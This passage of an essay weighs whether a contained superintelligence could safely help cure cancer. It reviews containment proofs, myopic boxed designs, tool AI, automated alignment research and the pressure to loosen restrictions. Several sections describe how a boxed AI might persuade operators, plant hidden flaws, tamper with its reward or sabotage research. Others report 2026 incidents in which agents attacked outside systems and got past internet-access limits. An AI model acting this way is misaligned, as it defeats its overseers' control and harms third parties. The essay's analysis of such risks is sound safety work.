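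Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that nobody would build a superintelligence just to choose from a list, since its developers want inventions that no human could produce. This is a good reply if the goal is to end cancer altogether, which probably requires new molecules and engineered cells. It is less convincing for more modest goals, because a combination of existing drugs that cured one type of cancer would be extremely valuable even though a person could have thought of it.

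### Whether curing cancer requires dangerous abilities

An AI that couldn't do anything dangerous would need little containment, so it matters whether an AI could be good enough at medicine to cure cancer without also being dangerous.

Much of the necessary knowledge is dual-use, including knowledge of the viruses that doctors use against tumours. Ordinary drugs pose a similar problem, because a system that can predict toxicity well enough to avoid it can also be used to design toxic molecules. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported trying this with their own drug-design software. They made it reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

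But that software was no danger to its owners, because it could not plan an escape or want one. The same is true of AlphaFold. People who use such tools do the planning themselves: they decide what to look for, which results to believe and what to test next. If they hand this work to the AI, it must be able to break a long project into steps and find ways around obstacles, and those abilities would also help it escape.

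Cancer research requires much less knowledge of human psychology. Evo 2 learned from DNA, and even human DNA, such as a tumour's genome, reveals little about how to persuade or manipulate people. This partly answers Chalmers's worry about giving a boxed AI information on humans. However, much medical knowledge exists only in writing, and an AI that reads millions of papers will also learn how people argue.

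Whether a useful box can be safe depends on what kind of cure we want. A team of scientists might well find a drug for one type of cancer using several narrow AI tools that could never threaten them. An AI would probably need general research ability to work out within a few years how to cure most of the 200 diseases called cancer, and it would be hard to give it that ability without making it dangerous.

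A dangerous ability causes harm only if the AI or one of its users has a reason to misuse it and the result gets out of the box.

### A proof that nobody can contain every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, offer a mathematical proof that total containment is impossible. It relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every program and input. The new proof goes as follows:

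1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker, which can always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program, T, and write a second program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people only if T stops. The checker could therefore tell us whether T stops.
4. This would work for every T, which Turing proved impossible. The perfect checker therefore can't exist.

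To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people.

The proof appears to be correct, but it rules out less than the title suggests. In the paper, containing an AI means stopping it whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. A more cautious checker could approve only what it can prove harmless. It would never approve anything harmful, but it would block some harmless programs, much as Lean rejects a true theorem if nobody has supplied a proof. Turing's result makes this unavoidable for a checker that handles arbitrary programs, but it doesn't show whether the loss of usefulness would be large or small.

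A box can also make it unnecessary to predict what the program will do. If the AI can only name one of 2,000 approved drugs, people need to know whether all 2,000 answers are safe, but not which one the AI will choose. They still have to make sure the box leaves the AI no other way to affect the world.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes a related objection. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, no procedure can check every program, but engineers can still check some programs, especially those designed to be easy to check. They have already proved that some operating systems work as specified. Even Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can ever fully control a superintelligence, accepts in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that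 they can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that engineers can verify only very restricted programs, and that such programs can't solve problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that developers could build a highly capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That may be possible, but today's most capable systems can run them. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, could write and run their own code.

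Alfonseca and colleagues accept in the 2021 paper that an approximate checker could have an error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. In a 2016 draft, they also pointed out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. People open apps anyway, with good reason, but the researchers questioned whether people could be equally confident about a superintelligence. That question is reasonable, but the proof can't settle it for any particular AI.

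### When the same advice helps an attacker

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, by Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, is about a different danger, that helpful advice will reach someone who wants to do harm. It models a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules but may be unable to calculate their best strategies, and a much more powerful AI gives advice.

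Suppose that a guard has to divide patrols between several buildings, and a burglar has to choose which one to rob. The burglar may be unable to work out his best strategy from scratch. But Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in almost every game of this kind, he can work it out fairly easily once he knows the guard's. Three things therefore can't all be true:

- The AI always gives the defender enough information to find her best strategy.
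- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't get enough information to find his.
- Both players receive the same advice, along with everything they need to understand it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker is at least as good at calculating as the defender. It is also interesting only if the attacker couldn't have found his strategy without help, which depends on an unproven conjecture in computer science that most experts believe.

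The paper illustrates the problem with a simpler numerical example. Two people each search one of two places for treasure, and if they both find it, they split it. Without advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If the AI privately tells the defender where it is, her average share rises to three quarters. If the AI tells them both, her share falls back to a half, so the advice hasn't helped her.

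Sometimes the AI can do better by choosing what to reveal. In another of the paper's games, a defender and an attacker face one of four equally likely situations. Knowing which one they are in helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. The defender wins half the time if the AI always reveals the situation, and three quarters of the time if it does so only when this helps her. A cancer project could try something similar by publishing the parts of its research that help doctors and keeping back those that would help someone build a weapon, though for an oncolytic virus these may be the same parts.

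Much of cancer research doesn't resemble these games, because there is no opponent who could exploit the AI's advice. If an AI finds that two old drugs work well together, it can safely tell everyone. The trade-off matters where the same knowledge could also be used to hurt people, and even there only if the advice is public. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users or encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it. A boxed AI with a small, vetted team could use both methods, although publishing a treatment would make some of the knowledge public.

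The AI in these games is on the defender's side, so the theorem doesn't show whether a misaligned AI would be safe in a box. Similarly, the halting-problem proof doesn't show whether a particular cancer project would leak a dangerous design.

### The case for imperfect containment

Defenders of containment argue that even a partly effective box gives people more time, while an AI that is only partly aligned could be catastrophic. Developers can also strengthen a box gradually. They can keep the AI's answers dry and technical, rotate the people who read them, and make sure none of those people can open the box.

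This is a good argument for using boxes, but it has limits. Extra time helps only if people use it well. A partly effective box could also fail catastrophically if the AI inside is capable enough, because the AI might need to escape only once. And rotating the staff wouldn't help Alice if the recipe itself is dangerous, since the next person would follow it too.

*An AI-in-a-box success model*, a post by a defender of boxing, agrees that this is the worst problem. It lists three dangers: the AI might persuade people to release it, escape by technical means, or give them plans with hidden flaws that help it later. The author thinks developers can deal with the first two by limiting the length of answers, wiping the AI's memory often and shielding the machine from radio signals. These precautions don't help with the third, so the author wants an AI with no reason to plant such flaws.

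One of the author's suggestions is a "reversely aligned" AI, which would much rather its human operators stay in power than another AI take over. It might still manipulate them, but it would want to give them good advice about stopping a rival AI. Nobody has worked out how to give an AI this preference, and having it wouldn't necessarily make the AI care about patients. The other suggestion, an AI that cares only about the near future, would be more useful for cancer research.

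### An AI that stops caring when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the most detailed design for a short-sighted boxed AI. They call it BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It works in episodes:

1. A human operator enters a sealed room that contains the computer, and the door locks.
2. The operator types a request, and the AI replies with text on a screen.
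3. They continue the conversation, and the operator gives the AI rewards along the way.
4. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends. The AI gets no reward for any time that was left.
5. The operator leaves and can use whatever the AI wrote.

The AI chooses its words only to get as much reward as possible in the current episode. By the time anything it wrote can affect the outside world, that reward is already fixed. Taking over the world would therefore earn it no more reward, even if it knew how.

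This answers the third premise in a new way. Alice can receive long instructions that she doesn't fully understand. The channel could carry harmful instructions, but the AI has no reason to send them. A drug from this AI would probably not need the extra years of trials that people would want if they suspected deliberate, delayed harm.

The AI learns partly from a human mentor, who sometimes takes over for a whole episode. It calls on the mentor less often as it expects to learn less from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that the AI will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better. For example, they argue that if the operator supplies enough relevant data about cancer, the AI will learn to predict the effects of treatments and propose groundbreaking research. But the data would have to include the right comparisons, and the AI can't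 make new measurements from inside the room.

There is a loophole. The reward is a number stored in the computer, so the AI might believe that someone could change it after the episode. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later tampers with the computer's memory. To prevent this, the design favours simple beliefs about what happens during an episode. It gives each possible model of the world a starting weight in proportion to

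β^ℓ

where ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses to predict events during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is a half, a model that needs ten more units of memory starts out 1,024 times less likely. Keeping track of the room and the outside world should take more memory than keeping track of the room alone, so the AI should come to believe that nothing outside the room affects its reward.

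Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the AI eventually becomes unambitious in this sense approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The proof assumes that accurate models containing the dangerous belief need more memory. Their evidence for this is limited. They found that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments, which they treat as a proof of concept. The proof also doesn't cover the period before the AI becomes unambitious, although they argue informally that the AI would learn very early that opening the door ends its reward.

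Nobody can build BoMAI, because it would have to consider an enormous number of models of the entire world. Its inventors call it "wildly intractable", but they hope that practical systems can copy its design one day.

### The trouble with short episodes

For cancer, the more serious problem is that the operator has to reward the AI before leaving the room. Nobody can test a drug on cells or patients in there, so the operator has to base the reward on how convincing the proposal looks. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a way around it. If a proposal turns out to be wrong, the operators can learn from the failure and ask the AI for the best argument against its next proposal, which should make them harder to fool.

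They argue that this kind of deception isn't dangerous, so people can safely keep trying until the method works. That is true of a failed proof and mostly true of a drug that fails on cells, but less true of a drug that harms people in a trial. The AI would get more reward for hiding a flaw than for admitting it, even though it wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone. Ordinary trials would catch many of those flaws because they measure what the drug does rather than how convincing it looks.

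*An AI-in-a-box success model* proposes testing each answer before rewarding it. People would make the long-term plan themselves, divide it into steps, and ask the AI only technical questions whose answers they can check quickly and act on without doing anything irreversible. The author, who used to work in high-frequency trading, gives the example of a program that predicts share prices. If 550 of its 1,000 trades in a day are profitable, that is good evidence that it works, because random guessing would do that well on fewer than one day in 1,000.

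Few questions about cancer have answers that people can check in a day. If the AI's reward depends on test results, it has to care about that reward until the results arrive, so a longer test gives it more time and more reason to interfere with the outside world. If people reward it before then, they reward whatever looks convincing. A short-sighted AI therefore suits early laboratory work best, and people would have to run the trials without letting the results affect its reward.

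Quick checks don't make an answer harmless either. The post's other examples include asking the AI for previously unknown security flaws in computers. People can test such an answer immediately, and it is dangerous because it works. The AI's short-sightedness would not stop operators from misusing its answers.

One reader of the post also commented that nobody knows how to verify or enforce any of these kinds of short-sightedness. Developers can train an AI on short episodes, but they can't yet confirm that its goals don't extend beyond them.

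### Narrow and non-agentic AI

Developers could build an AI that has no goals, or one that can do very little outside medicine, instead of making a capable AI short-sighted. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI". *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes it as a system in which one part would generate theories to explain data and another would use them to answer questions. It would estimate, for instance, the probability that a drug will shrink a tumour, without trying to influence the outcome.

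Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, has argued for "tool AI". His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* warns against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers can avoid the combination by giving up any one of the three. AlphaFold is extremely good at its job but isn't general, so it fits his description of tool AI well.

Either approach would weaken the third premise, since a system without goals has no reason to hide anything in its answers. Research might also lose fairly little by doing without an AI agent. An agent wouldn't be needed to choose experiments, because people could ask a Scientist AI how much they would learn from each possible experiment and then choose for themselves. As with a boxed AI, the research would have to wait for people between rounds, which would mainly slow short experiments.

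It is less clear whether anyone can build a very capable AI without goals. Mattsson and colleagues ask why such a system would not start to act in the world or try to change the conditions of its confinement. That is easier to answer for AlphaFold than for a system that understands all of science. Developers train today's most capable models to carry out long tasks, which is almost the opposite of what Bengio wants. Mattsson and colleagues also doubt that a very capable AI without goals would remain the only one, because building the first would prove that others were possible.

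A system without goals could still help someone do harm. The drug-design software that proposed the nerve agent VX had no goals, and its owners only had to change what it rewarded. Narrow and non-agentic AI could greatly reduce the danger from the AI itself, but people would still have to control who uses it.

### Asking a boxed AI to solve alignment

If none of these designs is good enough, developers could ask the boxed AI how to build an AI that reliably wants what people want, instead of asking it to cure cancer. They could then build the new AI and have it work on cancer without a box.

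Alignment research is much better suited to a box than medicine is. Most of its experiments consist of training and testing other AI models, so they can run from start to finish on computers inside the box, without growing cells or recruiting patients. Isolation would not hinder this research much, provided that the box contained enough computing power and some models to experiment on.

AI systems can already do some of this work. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described agents that studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This imitates the position of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved their methods, and Anthropic reported that they did better than human researchers.

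A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. These included deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The agents chose the training methods and data, and had to improve the model's scores on several safety tests at once without making it much less capable.

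The study measured success as the share of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. For a model that scored 60 out of 100, the agents' method would raise the score to 94 and the humans' method would raise it to 68. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could test and improve their methods repeatedly. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to produce a method and could not revise it after seeing the results.

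More impressively, the agents' best methods also worked on unseen tests, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with human researchers' ideas didn't improve the results, so a boxed AI might need little guidance for this kind of work.

The study's title describes these failures as "well-characterized", an important limitation because it means people already know what they look like and have tests for them. The agents could make progress because they could test whether each method had worked, much as Lean can check a proof. Nobody has a similar test for whether a superintelligence would turn on people once it could get away with it.

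### Who could check the answer

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes three ways a plan like this could fail. The AI might sabotage the research. It might fail to find a solution, though people would at least know they didn't have one. Or it might produce research that looks convincing but contains serious mistakes that nobody notices, leaving people confident in an AI that isn't safe. The paper concentrates on the third, which could happen even if the AI is trying to help. Alignment research includes many vaguely defined tasks, such as judging whether a set of tests is thorough enough, and people often can't tell whether the work was done well.

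Recent experience suggests that this worry is justified. After its models attacked real computer systems during tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment. The company's new tests, which include a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, should help it detect the same behaviour again, but it added them only after the failure. It had missed the problem even though its researchers could study the models for as long as they liked.

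Using many agents might make the problem worse, because Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A boxed alignment project would probably rely on large teams, since about 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes proof.

An alignment method is therefore more like a new molecule than a formal proof. People can test whether it does what the AI said it would, but they can't be sure how it will behave in conditions they haven't tried. They can start with small models and move gradually to larger ones, as doctors start with low doses. But a new model might be far more than 4.7 times as capable as the last, and might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A bad alignment method could also produce an AI that harms everyone, whereas a bad drug harms the people who take it.

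People could reduce this risk by asking for smaller answers. A boxed AI might find a flaw in a proposed method, write a test that an existing model fails, or prove a theorem about a simplified system. People can check each answer without trusting the AI, and an error would do limited damage. Such answers would help human researchers without replacing them, so this approach would be slower than asking for a complete solution. Developers could also keep the new AI boxed until they had more evidence that the method worked. In the meantime they could ask it about cancer, but they would have to check its answers as carefully as they checked the first AI's.

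## The pressure to loosen restrictions

A project that checks every answer this carefully may need to keep the AI boxed for ten years or more, and throughout that time the AI's owners will have reasons to loosen the restrictions. Whether the AI has achieved little or a great deal, they can hope it would achieve more with internet access or its own laboratory.

Owners are more tempted to remove a restriction when they expect to gain more from the same AI without it. Isolation barely slows an AI that proves theorems, so its owners have little to gain by ending the isolation. Restrictions on virology and toxicology hinder drug design much more, so the pressure to lift them is strong, although they guard against some of the worst accidents.

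Developers have already relaxed restrictions in small steps. The team at Ginkgo gave GPT-5 internet access halfway through its protein experiment, and Anthropic loosened Fable's biology restrictions after two months. When OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem, the researchers gave them more help and a better model. Each decision was reasonable, but a series of such decisions can remove restrictions that nobody would have agreed to remove all at once.

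### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that only advise people will lose out to AIs that act for themselves. One of his examples of an advisory AI predicts which chemical structures would make useful drugs and leaves the trials to doctors.

His first reason is economic. However fast the AI becomes, the people who approve its decisions limit the speed of the whole process. This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

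greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the time that people take)

If human work takes up half of the total time, improving the AI can at most double the speed. Suppose an AI spends nine hours on a task and a person spends one hour checking the result. Dropping the check would save a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, it needs only 5.4 minutes, so the same one-hour check takes up nearly all of the time, and dropping it would make the whole process 12 times as fast.

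The person may also stop being useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes one as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

This argument is convincing for share trading and programming, but less so for cancer research, where cells or tumours take weeks to grow and human checks add little to that time. The pressure to remove those checks should therefore be weakest in animal studies and clinical trials. However, companies mostly design their AIs for customers whose progress is limited by how fast people work rather than how fast cells grow, and then sell the same systems to laboratories.

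Gwern's second reason is that agents are better at thinking as well as acting. An AI can learn more from less data if it chooses what to read, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, researchers who analyse a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by doing nothing except answering questions. As he notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing.

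A boxed AI can have much of this freedom. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote their own code and divided up the work without live internet access. An AI could also design a trial that adapts to its results, for people to run. So Gwern's second reason is a better argument against AIs that only answer questions than against containment.

### Whether developers will use boxes at all

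In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "They won't." They point out that companies train AIs on internet-connected computers and let them run code. Companies also give AIs access to people's emails, photos and calendars, because an AI that can do more makes more money. People can't effectively monitor so many interactions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if one company did keep its AI tightly confined, a more reckless competitor would overtake it. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another supplement to their book, they add that companies are trying to build agents because customers want them.

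Recent products mostly support this. Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry* reported that by January 2026 Anthropic was selling Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks on a customer's computer. That month Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI. At the World Economic Forum, he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed slowing down but said "geopolitical adversaries" made it impossible. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised Amodei for essentially committing himself to the race on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

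Competition can lead a company to loosen restrictions against its own judgement. Suppose that two companies split a market evenly, and that either could take 70 per cent of it by being the only one to give its AI more access. Each company then gains by loosening its restrictions if its rival holds back, and has to loosen them if its rival already has, or be left with 30 per cent. Once both have done so, they split the market evenly again, but neither AI is as well contained as before.

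By September, some executives and researchers in this position felt unable to slow down safely on their own and wanted governments, rivals and other institutions to impose restraint on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once a person understands what is at stake.

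Still, companies do seem willing to box an AI for a test, a short project or a particular danger, so "They won't" is too strong. Developers regularly isolate their models for tests, and OpenAI says it isolated the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Anthropic also kept restrictions that made Fable unsuitable for professional drug development, which must have lost it customers. But nobody has yet shown that a company would keep its best AI in a box for years while competitors sold theirs freely.

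### What developers gave up in 2026

The best evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares is that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their agents left test environments. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that during a hacking test in July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also reached real organisations' computers.

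| Date | Company | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Training that prepares its latest models for release | The pause lasted two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The run started on 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Hacking tests by outside organisations, and some riskier kinds of training | The training pause lasted several weeks |
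| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI shelved the release |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent in training got past limits on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

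These pauses were a real sacrifice, but it is hard to tell how much they slowed science. The clearest clue is that OpenAI started the delayed run on 28 August, the same day it began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem eight days later. If this was the same run, the pause delayed one of the year's most important mathematical results, though probably by less than six weeks, because OpenAI did not trace the July attack to its own agents until 20 July.

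The September pause could have been more harmful. OpenAI defined tool use broadly, so a project like the Navier–Stokes search, in which thousands of agents ran code, would have had to stop. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts less than two weeks later, but the model could have written them before the pause. The immediate loss to cancer research was probably small, since cell cultures kept growing and trials kept recruiting patients. A long pause would matter more to scientists who rely on the newest models to analyse their data.

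Governments can also impose restrictions. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic temporarily shut the model down for everyone. Emma Pierson, who studies AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described this in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* and wrote that Fable's original biology restrictions had made it far less useful for cancer research than Anthropic's earlier, weaker models. That may be an exaggeration, because one of those models answered most of the biology questions that Fable would not.

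The companies had strong reasons to stop, since their own agents had just attacked other organisations. The pauses with known lengths were also short. Keeping a box shut is harder when nothing has gone wrong for five years and the AI inside appears close to a cure.

### The cost of a year's delay

A delay would also harm patients. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, Tristan Harris describes an argument that people who want faster AI call the "invisible graveyard": if AI could cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is letting people die. Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, takes the argument seriously but questions whether superintelligence could cure cancer.

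A simple sum shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. Cancer kills about 188,000 people a week, or 9.8 million a year, and about eight billion people are alive. Counting only those people:

reduction in risk needed = deaths caused by the delay / number of people alive

Delaying a complete cure by a year would lead to 9.8 million deaths, or about 0.12 per cent of the world's 8 billion people. A year of extra caution would therefore save as many lives on average as it lost if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.12 percentage points, say from 5 per cent to 4.88 per cent. Any larger cut would make the delay worthwhile.

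| What arrives late | Length of delay | Deaths caused by the delay | Reduction in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete cure for cancer | One year | 9.8 million | 0.12 |
| A complete cure for cancer | Six months | 4.9 million | 0.06 |
| Treatments that prevent a tenth of cancer deaths | One year | 980,000 | 0.012 |
| An end to all deaths | One year | 62 million | 0.78 |

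If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, a year's delay would need to remove only about a fortieth of that risk to be justified, but even removing all of the risk would not justify the delay for someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent.

A year's delay to the first cancer cures would cause far fewer than 9.8 million extra deaths. Cancer is many diseases and each treatment needs its own trials, so cures would arrive gradually. They also wouldn't reach everyone. In the notes to *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (2026), the journalist Jerusalem Demsas cites reports that about two thirds of people with hepatitis C don't get proper treatment, even though a cure exists.

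The sum also counts every death equally. Many cancer patients are old, while a catastrophe would kill children too. If a cure gave the average patient 15 more years, and the average person alive has 40 years left, counting years instead of lives would lower the 0.12 to about 0.05. On the other hand, the sum leaves out the pain of people who survive cancer and the other diseases that the same AI might cure.

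The largest omission is people who haven't been born. Counting everyone who might ever live would make preventing extinction far more important than curing cancer a year sooner. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that this applies to AI. The essay argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, intelligent life could still spread through the universe, so the disaster would affect only the eight billion people alive now. This argument works only if it doesn't matter whether there are future humans.

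Finally, a delay does not make anything safer by itself. If developers spent the year doing no safety research, patients would die for nothing.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Nick Bostrom, one of the authors of *Thinking Inside the Box*, has worked out how long people should wait if they care only about those now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that success would end ageing as well as cancer and give people about 1,400 more years on average, instead of 40. Launching at once would then lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone, x, satisfies

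(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. But it doesn't mean that people should accept such a risk, because waiting might lower it. If safety work removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula for the best wait in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], with r = −ln(1 − g)

Here p₀ is the risk today, m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. It gives these results:

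| Risk today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

If safety work is very slow, waiting improves safety too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, while a short wait is enough if the work is very fast.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system in "constrained environments". He therefore often favours developing the AI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This amounts to a case for a temporary box. A boxed AI could do a lot of mathematics and short laboratory work in that time, but the trials of a new cancer drug would take longer.

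The result depends heavily on what people value. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once, and he finds that accounting for this caution makes the best wait longer. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that an overall judgement would have to include important factors he had left out. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless called the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

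Bostrom thinks it relatively safe for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, much less than a cancer project would need. A government or an international agreement could keep the AI boxed for longer, but he warns that this could drive development into secret programmes or turn a brief pause into a permanent ban.

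### People who would rather wait

On Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old or ill should usually want superintelligence sooner, because they have less time to wait for it. Pierson is an exception. She hopes for delays, although she carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer by the age of 40. She wrote her essay at 35, a few weeks after surgeons removed her ovaries to protect her from cancer. Amodei, once her mentor, predicted in 2024 that powerful AI might cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent, but Pierson has decided to "wait a little longer for a cure", as quoted in Transformer.

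Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect to lose much by waiting. Like Kelly, she thinks slow experiments and trials will delay a cure however clever the AI is. She also thinks scientists have barely begun to use the AI they already have. If she is right, waiting would lead to far fewer deaths than the 9.8 million in the sum. Her willingness to accept the risk for herself is admirable, but it doesn't settle the matter for a patient with six months to live who thinks AI might help.

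Demsas asks whether people would want to live alongside an AI powerful enough to cure cancer. She is cautiously optimistic about AI in cancer research, and some of her best examples don't need anything like superintelligence. When doctors find breast cancer before it spreads, almost all patients are alive five years later, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread. Her notes cite a trial in which AI software contributed to a 12 per cent fall in cancers that appeared between routine screenings. Hospitals can use such software while the most capable AI stays in its box. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution*, an earlier discussion of what would be lost by delaying AI, similarly saw a middle ground between stopping AI and building systems that match people at everything.

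Ruxandra Teslo, the geneticist who questioned Amodei's hopes for one-year trials, argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026) that a cancer cure wouldn't make up for everything else AI might do. She says people mainly fear losing control over their lives, and cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64 per cent were worried about losing jobs to AI. She argues that work gives people status and purpose as well as money, so better medicine wouldn't compensate for losing it. Teslo considers curing disease a noble aim, but not one worth most people permanently losing their place in the world.

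She doesn't claim that people have to choose between the two, and with a boxed AI they might not have to. An AI that worked only on cancer and reported to a small team would take few jobs. But its owners would have to give up the money they could make by selling it for other work, which competition makes difficult.

### Pointing AI at cancer instead of slowing it

In a November 2026 article for Townhall, Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, proposed directing commercial pressure toward medicine instead of resisting it. He urged AI companies to "start curing disease" and stop racing to build AIs that design their own successors. He supports the agreement the companies signed at the White House in September, which lets outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, but he doesn't want development to stall while China's continues.

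Thayer wants a second agreement requiring each company to use at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serve users. He cites an estimate that the leading companies now use less than 40 per cent to run their models, and says the evaluators could check whether they complied. He also wants the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for science, to cure cancer before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, which he calls "very doable".

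Thayer's deadline is almost certainly unrealistic. It is just over two years away, and even successful cancer drugs usually need much longer than that for trials and approval. He thinks the bottleneck may now be computing power, but more of it wouldn't remove the time needed for trials and approval.

The first part of his plan is more promising, because it would reduce the resources companies put into building more capable AIs. But it wouldn't necessarily help cancer patients. The 75 per cent would cover all users, so a company could keep its promise by having its AI write more office emails. The plan could also increase the pressure to loosen the AI's restrictions, since customers pay more for an AI that can act on their behalf. An AI working on cancer would need secure isolation too, because agents can be dangerous even when they aren't designing their successors. The agents that attacked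 Hugging Face were taking a hacking test.
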